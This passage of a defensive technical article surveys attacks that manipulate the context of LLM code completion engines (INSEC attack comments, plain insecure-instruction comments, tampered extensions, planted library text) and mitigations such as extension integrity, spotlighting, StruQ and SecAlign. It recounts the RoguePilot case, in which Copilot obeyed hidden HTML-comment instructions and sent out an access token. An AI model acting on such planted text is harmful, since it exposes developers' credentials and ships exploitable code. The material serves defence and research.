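# Defending code completion engines against manipulated context

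## How code completion works and how its prompt is manipulated

Code completion is a feature of code editors that suggests code as a developer types. For a long time it suggested little more than the names of variables and functions that would fit at the cursor. Tools built on large language models, of which GitHub Copilot is the best known, now suggest whole lines and functions, which the developer accepts by pressing Tab. A completion engine is a service that generates these suggestions from the code before and after the cursor.

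The engine's only information about the task is the text the editor sends. In context manipulation, an attacker alters this text so that the engine suggests code the attacker wants. Researchers have shown that one added comment is often enough to replace a safe suggestion with an exploitable one. Defenders can control what enters the prompt, clean the prompt before the model processes it, monitor queries for signs of an attack, and check the code that comes back. How effective each defense can be depends on how the request is assembled and where the attacker can intervene.

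### How an editor builds a request

A basic completion request consists of a prefix, the code before the cursor, and a suffix, the code after it. Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, write the request as $q = (p, s)$. The engine $G$ returns a completion $c$, and the finished program is the concatenation $p + c + s$. Copilot at first sent only the prefix. GitHub (2023) explained that it had since moved to fill-in-the-middle, a method that marks which part of the prompt is prefix and which is suffix, so that a suggestion can fit the code on both sides of the cursor.

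Editors also send text from elsewhere in the project. Copilot's "neighboring tabs" feature searches other open files for passages that resemble the code being completed, regardless of who wrote them, and adds the best match to the prompt. GitHub found that a very low similarity threshold worked best, since even a poor match helped more than none, and that the feature increased the acceptance of suggestions by a relative 5%.

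Most of the code in a prompt can come from files other than the one being edited. *copilot internals*, an analysis of an early Copilot version, shows a captured request in which a file path takes up the first 23 characters of the prompt, a snippet from a similar file the next 2,196, and the code before the cursor the last 923. About 70% of what the model received as text preceding the cursor therefore came from another file. This is a single request from an old version, but other tools gather context in much the same way. According to its *Context selection* documentation, the coding extension Continue always includes the code before and after the cursor, adds definitions of functions and types used near the cursor, and looks up imported symbols.

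Since 2025 some editors have also offered next edit suggestions, which propose changes elsewhere in the file or in other files without the developer requesting them. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Tab, Tab, Bug*, examined the source code of two such systems, Copilot in Visual Studio Code and the Zed editor. They found six kinds of material in the prompt: recently viewed code, the edit history, the code structure around the cursor, functions in other files that the current code depends on, an outline of the file, and current error messages. The edit history includes text that the developer typed and then undid. Just opening a file can put part of it into the next prompt, and the developer is not notified.

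### Why the model cannot tell whose instructions it follows

By the time the model processes a request, all of this material has become one sequence of text. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, a study from the University of Oxford, give a compact description of the problem. They divide the context into a region $D$, which the developer wrote, and an untrusted region $U$, which holds imported files, pasted snippets, retrieved examples and the output of other tools. The model draws its completion from

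$$\pi(\cdot \mid D \cup U),$$

that is, from a probability distribution over possible completions given everything in both regions. Once the two regions are joined, the expression no longer records which of them a given sentence came from.

Developers routinely steer a completion engine by writing a comment that describes the code they want next, and an engine that ignored comments would be much less useful. But the engine also tends to follow comments that arrived with a forum snippet or a third-party library. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that acts on behalf of someone who has none. Here, the engine has authority because the developer asked it to complete the code, but it uses that authority to follow a comment that someone else planted.

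Headings in the prompt do not by themselves show who wrote the text under them. Zed's prompt, as Lyu and colleagues reproduce it, sorts the context under headings such as recently viewed code and edit history, which record where the text was in the editor. A file under "recently viewed" may be the developer's own work or a stranger's.

### Measuring harm, usefulness and detection

Studies of these attacks sort weaknesses by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard numbered list of software weakness types. For example, CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which user input becomes part of a database command, and CWE-22 is path traversal, in which a user reaches files outside the intended folder.

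The vulnerability rate measures harm. It is the share of completions, on security-relevant tasks, that contain the weakness tested for. Jenko and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{vulRate}(G) = \mathbb{E}_{(p,s)\sim D_{\mathrm{vul}}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim G(p,s)}\big[\mathbf{1}_{\mathrm{vul}}(p+c+s)\big]\Big].$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{vul}}$ is a set of tasks that a programmer could solve either safely or unsafely. The function $\mathbf{1}_{\mathrm{vul}}$ returns 1 if the finished program contains the weakness and 0 if it does not. Its value usually comes from static analysis, which checks code for weaknesses without running it. The formula averages this value over many completions of each task and then over the tasks.

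Usefulness needs a separate measure, because code can be insecure and still do its job. The starting point is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ completions passes all the unit tests (small automatic checks of behaviour) for a task. With $k = 1$ it is simply the share of tasks solved at the first attempt. The pass ratio then compares an engine $G'$, whose prompts someone has changed, with the original engine $G$:

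$$\mathrm{passRatio@}k(G', G) = \frac{\mathrm{pass@}k(G')}{\mathrm{pass@}k(G)}.$$

If an engine solves 60% of its tasks before a change and 54% afterwards, its pass ratio is 90%. Attackers want a ratio close to 100% so that the developer notices nothing, and defenders who edit prompts want the same so that developers keep using the tool.

A detector's recall is the share of attacks it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. A low false positive rate matters a great deal here because editors send requests almost continuously. At a rate of 1%, a developer whose editor sends 500 harmless requests a day would see about five false alarms. Recall measured only on attacks that predate the defence likely overstates how well the detector would do against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it.

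### INSEC: one comment in every request

INSEC is the most thorough demonstration of context manipulation against completion engines. Jenko and colleagues at ETH Zurich and the University of California, Berkeley, presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Their attacker has only black-box access, meaning he can send requests to the engine and receive completions but cannot inspect or change the model. He wants the engine to suggest insecure code frequently in sensitive places, behave normally everywhere else, and respond without noticeable delay.

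INSEC inserts a short attack string, formatted as a comment, on the line above the cursor and leaves the suffix alone. The same string goes into every request, including those unrelated to security, so the attacker needs no mechanism for choosing which requests to alter. An automated search finds the string in advance by testing many candidates against an engine and keeping those that produce vulnerable code most often. Most of the resulting strings mix words and code fragments with symbols from several alphabets, so they make little sense to a human reader. The developer never sees the comment because it is added only to the request, not to the file on screen.

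In one example, the developer has written the start of a function that fetches a support ticket by its number, and the engine has to supply the line with the database query. The unmodified Copilot proposed the first version below. With INSEC active, Copilot built the query by string formatting, as in the second version.

```python
# secure: the value travels separately from the command
res = cur.exec("SELECT * FROM t WHERE id = ?", (q_id,))

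# insecure: the value becomes part of the command
res = cur.exec("SELECT * FROM t WHERE id = '{}'".format(q_id))
```

The question mark in the secure version is a placeholder. The database receives the command and the ticket number separately, and treats the number purely as data. In the insecure version a visitor who types SQL syntax in place of a ticket number can change what the command does. For an ordinary ticket number both versions return the same row, so a unit test passes either way. (The weakness resembles the one that the attack itself exploits, a mixture of instructions and data in a single string. Databases have a dependable remedy in the placeholder, and prompts have nothing as dependable so far.)

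To measure how often this happens, Jenko and colleagues assembled 12 completion tasks for each of 16 CWEs in five languages: Python, JavaScript, Ruby, Go and C/C++. They used a third of the tasks to find the attack strings, a third to tune the method and a third to test it, with 100 completions per task. They checked the results with CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, using queries chosen for each weakness. In a manual check of 50 samples, 98% of the vulnerabilities CodeQL reported were real. To measure correctness, they removed single lines from programs in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems with unit tests, and had the engines fill them in.

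The engines were StarCoder-3B, three sizes of StarCoder2, CodeLlama-7B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, and the Copilot plug-in. The vulnerability rate, averaged over the 16 CWEs, rose by around 50 percentage points on every engine, and by up to 60. On GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, it rose from 22% to 73%. Correctness fell by less than 22% in relative terms, and the loss was close to zero on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and Copilot. Developing the string for one CWE cost at most $5.80 on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, and an estimated $6 to $12 in rented computing time on the open models.

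Results varied considerably around these averages. On CodeLlama-7B, the attack raised the vulnerability rate above 90% for more than a third of the weaknesses, in several cases from near zero. It did not increase the rate for cross-site scripting in JavaScript or improper input validation in Python, because the engine already produced vulnerable code most of the time. Some attack strings reduced correctness by a quarter or more, while others barely affected it. An attacker can also combine strings for several weaknesses in the same request. With four strings on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, both the vulnerability rate and the pass ratio remained high. With all 16, the vulnerability rate was still almost twice that of the unattacked engine.

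It is harder to say how far the result applies to current products, because all the engines date from 2024 or earlier, and the Copilot version is from June 2024. Jenko and colleagues observed that larger StarCoder2 models lost less correctness under attack than smaller ones, and inferred that more capable future models may be even more vulnerable. This is plausible, since a better model follows a stray comment where it applies and ignores it elsewhere. But the inference extrapolates from one family of open models, and newer engines may also have been trained against insecure code, which would tend to make them less vulnerable.

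### Attacks in plain language

A filter for strange text might catch INSEC's strings, but two later studies show that ordinary-looking comments can cause the same harm.

In *A Simple Adversarial Attack against Code Completion Engines*, Zhao and Geng (2025) present ABCC, which has a language model write a short, natural comment instead of searching for a string. The comment fits the surrounding code and steers the engine towards the weakness. On GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, the only engine they report on, the share of completions that were vulnerable rose from 18% to 68% across 12 CWEs in two languages. They cite an increase of 277.7% and in places call it absolute, but it is relative. The absolute increase is 50 percentage points, about the same as INSEC's.

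The evidence for ABCC is weaker than INSEC's, however. Language models did most of the work of identifying vulnerable code, and security experts reviewed a sample. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct found no obvious fault in code for which GPT-4 listed a possible buffer overflow and path traversal. Zhao and Geng ran the code by hand and report no significant loss of function, but they give no pass ratio. ABCC suggests that readable comments can work about as well as optimised ones on an older engine, but its reported figure is very uncertain.

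In the Oxford study, from October 2026, Munir and colleagues used an even simpler attack, with no optimisation or disguise. They wrote 700 small web request handlers in Python, covering ten classes of weakness, and put a comment in each that openly stated the insecure objective. Ten open models with between 3 and 13 billion parameters completed each handler once. A completion counted as vulnerable if a combination of five detectors found any weakness of at least medium severity. Depending on the model, between 77.4% and 92.3% of the completions were vulnerable, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% on 700 ordinary programming tasks without such comments. Of the vulnerable completions, 86% to 91% were rated high or critical.

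Choosing a different model from this set would have helped little. The largest, CodeLlama with 13 billion parameters, had a rate of 77.6%, almost the same as the 77.4% for the 7-billion-parameter StarCoderBase. A 3-billion-parameter Granite model had the highest rate. Base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, averaged 86.5%, and instruction-tuned models averaged 84.5%. In three pairs with both versions of the same model, the tuned version's rate was lower by 2.7, 3.7 and 8.1 points. Instruction tuning therefore did not cause the behaviour and removed little of it.

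The contrast between 77–92% and 2–5% needs some care because the benign tasks used different scaffolds from the attack tasks. Every attack task was a handler in which user input reaches a sensitive operation, whereas most of the ordinary tasks gave the model little opportunity to write anything dangerous. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not present the ratio of 17 to 49 between the two conditions as the effect of the comment alone. Work they cite from 2022 suggests that a fairer baseline would be much higher. In that work, Pearce and colleagues found weaknesses in roughly 40% of Copilot's completions in security-relevant scenarios with no attacker involved. INSEC's figures give a cleaner estimate of what a comment adds because they come from the same tasks with and without the comment.

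The wording of the request also limits what the experiment shows. The template told the model to complete all parts of the code marked by comments of exactly this type, which pointed it to the insecure instruction. An ordinary inline request contains no such sentence. The experiment shows that these models do not refuse or correct an openly insecure instruction, but it is weaker evidence of how they treat a comment in an imported file that the request does not mention.

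The result holds up better when the detectors change. Without the hand-written pattern rules, which might have favoured the expected answer, the attack rate was still about 62% to 79% for eight of the models and 46% to 54% for the other two. The comment's position made no clear difference either. The rates for two models stayed between 70% and 87% whether the comment was at the top, middle or bottom of the file, though with only 30 scenarios per position the test could have missed a moderate effect. Jenko and colleagues did find that position mattered for the much shorter strings used in INSEC, and that the line above the cursor gave the best balance of harm and correctness. A defence that cleans only the lines near the cursor would therefore work better against INSEC than against plain instructions.

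### Tests on products of 2026

The Oxford team tested models without the system prompts, context selection and filters that surround them in a product. The team gives only one example from a newer system, dated July 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused a direct request to write an insecure assignment, then wrote it when the same objective appeared as a comment in a completion task.

Lyu and colleagues tested Cursor, Copilot, Trae and Zed by hand, using ten cases for each of twelve types of risk. They found insecure suggestions in 77.92% of the 480 trials, with little difference between the four editors. Some of the risk types concern the developer's interaction with the editor rather than the context. In the five types where the bad material came from the context, the average was 84.5%. When the prompt contained insecure code from the project's tests, all four products reproduced the pattern in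 production code in every case. After a developer typed a password into the code and then undid the edit, the products suggested the password again in 90% of cases. Results for edit history varied between products, with Cursor repeating an insecure pattern from earlier edits in 80% of cases and Zed in none.

With ten cases per cell, one case moves a product's figure by ten percentage points, and the results table gives no rate for the same cases with a clean context. More importantly, there was no outside attacker, as the insecure code was already in the same codebase. The study shows that 2026 products carry bad context over into their suggestions, which is the mechanism an attacker needs, but it did not test whether an outsider could get text into that context.

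*ImportSnare* (2025), a study of attacks through retrieved documentation, gives one example of that missing step, in which manipulated reference documentation led Copilot in Visual Studio Code to recommend a malicious package for a data-processing task. Neither work measures how often an outside attacker would succeed against a 2026 completion product. The closest figure is still INSEC's, for the Copilot of June 2024.

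### Where the attacker stands

The attacks above place the attacker in different positions, and a defence that works well against one may have nothing to observe in another.

An attacker can alter completion requests before they reach the model. Jenko and colleagues built, but did not distribute, a harmless-looking Visual Studio Code extension that altered the installed Copilot extension so that every request carried the added comment. They also mention intercepting requests, supply-chain attacks, and services that resell access to a commercial engine and alter the prompts on the way. The attacker needs access to the developer's machine or the route to the model, and then controls every later request. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow*, an undated training page, notes that prompts travel over an encrypted connection, but this protects them only on the network, and a malicious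 extension alters them before they are sent.

Planting content requires no such foothold. The attacker writes text into a file, library or snippet and waits for an assistant to pick it up as context. *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (2026) describes a contributor who adds seemingly helpful documentation to a popular open-source library, whose advice favours an outdated hash function or omitting input checks. One planted passage can reach many developers, but the attacker cannot control when it enters a prompt or what appears next to it, and a reviewer may find it because the text is not hidden.

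In the remaining position, the attacker is a customer. To develop an optimised string, he queries the service many times from his own account, with small variations. This stage has no victim and is preparation for tampering or planting. An attacker can skip it by writing a plain instruction, or partly avoid it by developing the string on an open model he runs himself.

| Attacker's position | Controls on what enters the prompt | Cleaning or filtering the prompt | Query monitoring | Checking the returned code |
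|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing requests in transit | Not visible: the text arrives after the editor has chosen its sources | Visible if the filter runs on the provider's servers | Visible if the same string recurs in request after request | The resulting weakness is visible |
| Planting content | Visible: the editor can exclude the file or mark its origin | Visible in the prompt | Faint: the text appears only when an assistant picks up the file | The resulting weakness is visible |
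| Querying the service to develop an attack | Not visible: the attacker supplies his own files | Each trial prompt is visible | Visible as many near-identical requests | Insecure completions are visible, but only in the attacker's account |

Where a defence runs matters as much as its type. A filter inside the editor runs before a malicious extension changes the request, and the same extension may be able to switch it off. A filter at the provider avoids both problems, but it receives one assembled prompt and may no longer be able to tell which file a passage came from. Microsoft says that a proxy server blocks attempts to manipulate Copilot's prompt before the model receives it, and that the output is checked for common weaknesses such as SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Microsoft's page gives no detection rates for either defence. It is also undated, so it does not show whether INSEC's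 2024 test on Copilot ran against these filters or came before them.

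## Controlling what reaches the prompt and marking where it came from

Before the model processes anything, defenders can protect the software that assembles the request and control which text goes into it. Extension security is the main protection against tampered requests, in which a program on the developer's machine changes the prompt after the editor has assembled it. It does little against planted content, which reaches the prompt through the editor's normal operation. To counter planted content, defenders have to choose the context more carefully or tell the model which parts the developer did not write.

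### Keeping malicious extensions away from the request

The INSEC demonstration depended on the access that Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, gives to extensions. Jenko and colleagues' malicious extension found the Copilot extension's folder and inserted a short JavaScript function into Copilot's source code, without the developer having to activate anything.

Any extension could do the same. According to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*, VS Code extensions run with the same permissions as the editor, so they can read and write files, make network requests, start other programs and change settings. Even an extension that only formats text has enough access to rewrite an AI assistant installed beside it.

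Microsoft places most of its protection in the Visual Studio Marketplace, the official store for extensions. The Marketplace scans every new package and update with several antivirus engines, then runs each one in an isolated virtual machine to observe its behaviour. If Microsoft later confirms that an extension is malicious, it removes the extension from the store and VS Code uninstalls it from developers' machines. *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (June 2025) reported that Microsoft had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code since January and removed 110. These figures don't include malicious extensions that went unnoticed, so they don't show what share the scanning catches.

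At least one case suggests that the scanning misses malicious extensions that work as advertised. The Hacker News' *Malicious VS Code AI Extensions with 1.5 Million Installs* (2026) describes two AI coding assistants on the official marketplace that provided working autocomplete while sending every opened file and edit to outside servers. Both were still available when Koi Security published its findings. Because such an extension assembles the completion requests itself, it would not need to tamper with Copilot.

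The VS Code Marketplace signs each extension at publication, and VS Code checks the signature at installation. A valid signature shows that the package is the one the Marketplace published, but not that the real developer wrote it or that the files have stayed the same since installation.

The first gap mattered in May 2026, when someone published a malicious version of Nx Console, a genuine extension with more than 2.2 million installations. The maintainers traced the breach to a colleague's leaked GitHub credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised Nx Console 18.95.0 Targeted VS Code Developers with Credential Stealer* (2026). Because the Marketplace signs everything it publishes, the malicious version would have passed the signature check. If publishers also had to sign their extensions, as Microsoft planned in 2025 for its own, the attacker would also need the publisher's signing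 key. This would help less if the key were on the same compromised machine.

INSEC exploits the second gap by changing Copilot after installation. The editor could detect this by storing a cryptographic hash of every extension file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and recomputing it each time before loading the extension. If a function had been added to Copilot, the hashes would no longer match. Microsoft's two accounts of its protections describe a check at installation but no later integrity check. A malicious extension with the editor's permissions might still replace the stored hashes, or interfere with Copilot while it runs without changing its files. The check would be much stronger if the operating system kept the hashes where extensions could not write to them.

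Visible signs of trust have similar limits. The blue check mark beside a publisher's name shows that the publisher owns a web domain and has been in good standing for at least six months. OX Security found that it could add functions to an extension and keep the check mark. According to The Hacker News (2025), Microsoft replied that this behaviour was by design and that signature verification would keep an altered package out of the Marketplace, but OX could still exploit the flaw in late June 2025. Both can be true if the developer installs the package from a file obtained elsewhere. The usual advice is to install only from the official store.

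Since version 1.97, VS Code has also asked developers to confirm that they trust a publisher when they first install one of its extensions. This confirmation may stop someone from installing an imitation, but it does not help against a malicious update from a publisher they already trust. Since its June 2026 releases, VS Code has waited two hours before automatically installing a new version of an extension (GitHub, 2026). The malicious version of Nx Console was available for only 11 minutes, so this delay would probably have protected everyone who relied on automatic updates.

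In October 2026, a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available to users of the Cursor editor for about 11 hours, so two hours would not have been enough. At most 5,000 people were affected, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). Microsoft's terms reserve its marketplace for its own products, so Cursor, Windsurf and other editors built on the VS Code codebase rely on Open VSX, a separate store run by the Eclipse Foundation, and Microsoft's scanning does not protect their users. Mascellino (2026), in *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data*, reported 77 counterfeit extensions on Open VSX in August.

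These incidents are good evidence that INSEC's delivery route is practical, although none of the reports describes an extension that altered completion requests. The attackers wanted credentials, source code or access to the machine. However, in the Claude Code case, the attacker's code sat at the start of the assistant's own program file, where it could have changed the assistant's prompts instead.

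Companies can also restrict their developers to a list of approved extensions, which VS Code can enforce. This does not reduce completion quality, though developers lose some choice of tools. The list would exclude most counterfeits and obscure extensions but not a compromised update to an approved extension, so companies would still need to limit how quickly updates reach their machines.

### Why the filter belongs at the service

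If a malicious extension does get through, a sanitiser may still remove what it added. A sanitiser is a program that removes or rewrites suspect parts of a prompt before the model processes it. Whether it can help depends on where it runs. Jenko and colleagues describe the attacker's change as a function $f^{\mathrm{adv}}$ applied to the request $q$. Let $h$ be the sanitiser and $G$ the completion engine. If the sanitiser runs in the editor and the malicious extension acts after it, the developer receives a completion from

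$$G\big(f^{\mathrm{adv}}(h(q))\big).$$

The extension adds the attack string after the cleaning, so even a perfect sanitiser would fail. If the sanitiser runs at the service, the order is reversed:

$$G\big(h(f^{\mathrm{adv}}(q))\big).$$

An attack string added before the sanitiser runs has to survive it. An attacker can always add the string after a sanitiser in the editor has run, but not after one on the provider's servers.

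The service's task is harder than the formula suggests, because it receives the altered request without the original and has to judge an added comment by its content alone. Digitally signing each request would add little protection, since a malicious extension could change the text before the editor signs it. The attacker could also avoid the provider's filter by redirecting requests to his own model. Jenko and colleagues judged this expensive, because the substitute would have to match the quality and speed of a commercial engine to go unnoticed.

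### Choosing which files contribute

The simplest defence against planted content is to leave it out of the prompt. An editor that sends only the current file keeps out anything planted in a library or a neighbouring file, but a snippet that the developer pasted into the current file would still reach the model.

Leaving out other files makes suggestions less relevant. GitHub measured a modest gain in acceptance from its neighbouring-tabs feature, which gives a rough idea of what developers would lose. The loss is probably greater in newer tools that draw most of their context from the wider project.

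An editor can also be more selective about context, since it has each file's path and can often find out from version control who last changed it. It could take context from the project's own source files and exclude downloaded libraries, files from outside the project, and test code. Test code is a good candidate for exclusion because current products readily copy insecure patterns from it.

Libraries are harder to exclude because the engine needs their function names and argument types to write correct calls. The editor could send only these declarations, without comments or function bodies, which would leave an attacker very little room for an instruction. But programmers also use library comments to mark obsolete functions and inputs that need checking, so omitting them could make some suggestions less secure. This tradeoff has to be measured on real projects, using both the vulnerability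 rate and the pass ratio.

### Workspace trust and its critics

Workspace Trust is VS Code's main tool for separating trusted folders from untrusted ones. Microsoft (2021) explained that the editor prompts the developer to decide because it cannot determine whether code is malicious or where it came from, whereas the developer usually knows the source.

According to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*, VS Code opens an unfamiliar folder in Restricted Mode and shows a banner that lets the developer trust it. In Restricted Mode, the developer can still read and edit code, but VS Code disables AI agents, tasks and debugging, and by default it blocks the terminal. It also disables extensions unless their makers have declared that they support the mode. Inline completion therefore works only if the maker of the completion extension has declared this support.

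The feature is meant to stop a project from running code automatically. It limits context manipulation only as a side effect, because a disabled assistant reads nothing. Once the developer trusts a folder, the protection ends for everything in it and its subfolders, including libraries installed inside the project and any comment that another contributor adds later. Microsoft suggests keeping trusted repositories under one parent folder and unfamiliar ones under another, but this does not distinguish between authors within a project.

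When a developer working in a trusted folder opens a file from outside it, VS Code offers to open the file in a new restricted window. Some editors add recently viewed code to the prompt, so choosing the separate window should keep the file from influencing later suggestions in the trusted one.

Critics argue that the decision to trust a project is a formality. In October 2026, the security firm Forever Security described how a malicious project could read other files on a developer's computer after one click. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, Microsoft and Anthropic declined the firm's reports, citing Workspace Trust, though Anthropic accepted a report that another firm, Noma Security, filed a day later. Gal Weizman of Forever Security responded that AI tools are unusable in an untrusted project, "so everyone just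 hits 'Trust'", and that the trust prompt gives users no protection.

The vendors' position is reasonable for code execution but less convincing for context. A developer who trusts a project has told the editor to run its code, and the editor cannot then make an arbitrary program safe. But a developer may trust a project enough to run it without wanting the assistant to follow every comment in it, and VS Code has no setting for that combination. Microsoft cautions in *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* that trust permits access or execution but does not certify that the results are safe.

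However, Weizman probably overstates his case. He gives no figures on how many developers accept without looking. VS Code also now opens new folders in Restricted Mode by default, without an initial dialogue, so someone who only wants to read the code is protected without having to decide anything. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises reviewing an unfamiliar project in this mode before trusting it. The weakness remains for anyone who wants AI assistance with the project, since they have to trust the folder first.

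### Hidden text and the RoguePilot case

Reviewing a project helps only if the reviewer can see the text the model will receive. RoguePilot, a vulnerability that Orca Security found in GitHub Codespaces, shows how the model can receive text the reviewer doesn't see. Codespaces is a cloud service that provides ready-made VS Code environments with Copilot. When a developer started an environment from a GitHub issue, a page for reporting bugs or requesting features, GitHub automatically passed the issue's description to Copilot as a prompt.

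The researchers first added a visible sentence to an issue asking Copilot to talk like a pirate, and Copilot did. They then put instructions into an HTML comment, which GitHub does not display. When the developer opened the Codespace, Copilot read the hidden text and followed it. After several further steps, it sent an access token to an outside server, which let the researchers take over the repository. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, according to The Hacker News. Workspace Trust would not have interrupted the attack, because VS Code trusts Codespaces automatically.

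RoguePilot used an agent that could run commands. A completion engine that only suggests code could not have caused the same damage, but the route into the prompt is relevant to both. A developer who read the issue carefully on GitHub would have found nothing wrong with it. Orca recommends that vendors treat text from repositories, issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) as untrusted and not prompt an assistant with it automatically. For a completion engine, the editor could also list the sources behind a suggestion and show their raw text. Few developers would check this for every suggestion, but it would help them trace a bad one.

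### Labelling untrusted text

Some untrusted text has to stay in the prompt because the engine needs it. The editor can then mark its provenance, meaning where it came from. In the notation that Munir and colleagues use for developer-written context $D$ and untrusted context $U$, a labelling function $\ell$ changes the model's distribution from $\pi(\cdot \mid D \cup U)$ to

$$\pi(\cdot \mid D,\ \ell(U)).$$

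The label helps only if the editor classifies the text correctly, the attacker cannot forge or remove the label, and the model gives labelled text less authority than the developer's own.

Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds the labels when the editor builds the prompt and needs no retraining. The editor encloses each untrusted passage in delimiters and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. For a function from a third-party library, the result might look like this:

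```python
# begin quoted file vendor/cache_utils.py (mark 7f3a)
def make_key(user_id, path):
    ...
# end quoted file (mark 7f3a)
```

Under a separate instruction in the prompt, the model may use names and types from the quoted file but must not follow directions in it. The editor generates a new random mark for each request. Otherwise, an attacker could put a fake closing line in his file, and the text after it would appear to come from the developer.

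A stronger form of spotlighting places a marker symbol throughout the untrusted text, for example between words, so that every part of it is labeled. This works better for prose than for code, because a completion engine may copy the symbols into its suggestion, and in Python even a change in spacing can alter what a program does.

Spotlighting adds only a few words to the prompt, but it relies on the model obeying the instruction about labels over any instruction inside the labelled text. Microsoft's warning about agents applies here: "Instructions guide behavior, but aren't enforcement." An attacker who knows the defence may also avoid instructions and present the insecure choice as a fact about the project's conventions. The model may then follow that convention because it is allowed to use the labelled text as reference material.

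### Training the model to respect the labels

StruQ, SecAlign and the instruction hierarchy address the same weakness by changing the model's training.

StruQ gives instructions and data separate channels. The application marks the start of each channel with reserved separators, and a filter deletes any copies of them from the data so that outside text cannot pass for an instruction. The model's developers then train it on examples in which the data contains an instruction, and the correct answer ignores that instruction and follows the one in the instruction channel. The model learns to treat a sentence as a command only if it is in the instruction channel.

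SecAlign uses preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Suppose that a prompt $x$ asks for a database query and includes a planted comment recommending string formatting. The preferred answer $y^{+}$ uses a placeholder, and the rejected answer $y^{-}$ follows the comment. A common form of preference training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right).$$

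Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed copy from before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training penalises departures from that copy. The expression gets smaller as training makes the placeholder more likely and string formatting less likely. StruQ's training shows the model only the right answer, while SecAlign also shows it the specific mistake to avoid.

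Under the instruction hierarchy (Wallace et al., 2024), a model is trained to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. Instructions from the company operating the application rank first, then the user's, then text from web pages or tools. In code completion, there is often no explicit conflict. A developer who pauses in the middle of a function has not written an instruction to use a secure query, so a planted comment may not contradict any higher-ranked instruction. A standing instruction from the provider to write secure code would create the conflict required for the hierarchy to apply.

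Munir and colleagues discuss all four methods but test none of them, and apparently no one has published measurements of how any of them affects a completion engine's vulnerability rate or pass ratio. Munir and colleagues point out that the methods assume a reliable distinction between instructions and data, and they cite work by Zverev and colleagues (2024) showing that current models do not maintain it robustly. On general assistant tasks, adaptive attackers have bypassed both spotlighting and the defenses of models trained with StruQ and SecAlign.

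### Why completion is a difficult case

These methods suit tasks where the model can separate its instructions from the material it works on. An assistant that summarises an email can ignore any requests in it and still write a good summary. A completion engine, however, has to imitate the code around it. It needs the library's function names, the project's error handling and the style of neighbouring files, and much of this may come from people the developer doesn't know.

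Treating such text as data is therefore not enough. An engine can ignore every instruction in a file and still copy its insecure way of building a database query. The products that Lyu and colleagues tested copied insecure test code in this way, and that code contained no instructions for a label to neutralise. Provenance marking protects better against planted comments than against planted code, and an attacker facing a well-trained model could switch from comments to code.

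Many completion models also have no way to label text with a rank or a channel. The input to a base model trained to fill in missing code is divided only into a prefix and a suffix, which do not record who wrote the code. The four base models in the Oxford study had no chat template, the fixed format that separates a system message from a user message, so Munir and colleagues used a plain prompt with headings for the task, the input and the completed code. Developers would have to add roles to such a model through further training before it could follow an instruction hierarchy.

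Ordinary instruction tuning does not fill this gap. Tuned models did slightly better in the Oxford study, but the difference could be due to chance, since its 90% confidence interval ran from 9.5 percentage points in their favour to 5.5 points against them. A weak effect is unsurprising because this tuning teaches a model to follow instructions, not to check where they came from.

A developer of completion models could adapt StruQ's approach by adding a separate channel for untrusted context alongside the prefix and suffix. Training examples would be fairly easy to make. The developer could plant an insecure comment in a file that the editor would retrieve from an existing project, and keep the original secure line as the correct completion. The training set would also need harmless library comments that the model should use, such as a note that a function returns seconds rather than milliseconds.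 Without them, the model might learn to ignore everything in the untrusted channel and make more mistakes when calling unfamiliar code.

The editor would still have to put each passage into the right channel, which is hardest in the file the developer is working on. A pasted forum snippet is untrusted, but it becomes part of the prefix like any other code. The editor could record the paste while the file is open. After the developer saves and commits the file, though, version control lists the developer as the author of the pasted lines, including any planted comment.

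## Deleting comments, restricting characters and adding security reminders

Neither the editor nor version control can always trace who wrote a passage, so some suspect text will reach the service. The service can still apply a fixed rule to every prompt, such as deleting all comments, removing unusual characters or adding a line that asks for secure code. Fixed rules run quickly and don't require anyone to decide whether a passage is malicious, but attackers can easily anticipate them. Jenko and colleagues tried three such rules against INSEC, their attack that adds one short comment to every request.

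The prompt below shows what each rule removes and leaves. A developer is writing `get_ticket`, and the editor has added a setting and the function `find_report` from a colleague's files. The text in square brackets stands for a planted comment.

```python
USE_RAW_QUERIES = False

def find_report(cur, name):
    return cur.exec("SELECT * FROM r WHERE name = '{}'".format(name))

def get_ticket(cur, q_id):
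    # return the matching row, or None if the ticket is closed
    # [planted comment in favour of string formatting]
    res =
```

The planted comment in this prompt recommends building the query by string formatting, and `find_report` already builds its query that way. Both make the engine more likely to write code vulnerable to SQL injection.

### Deleting every comment

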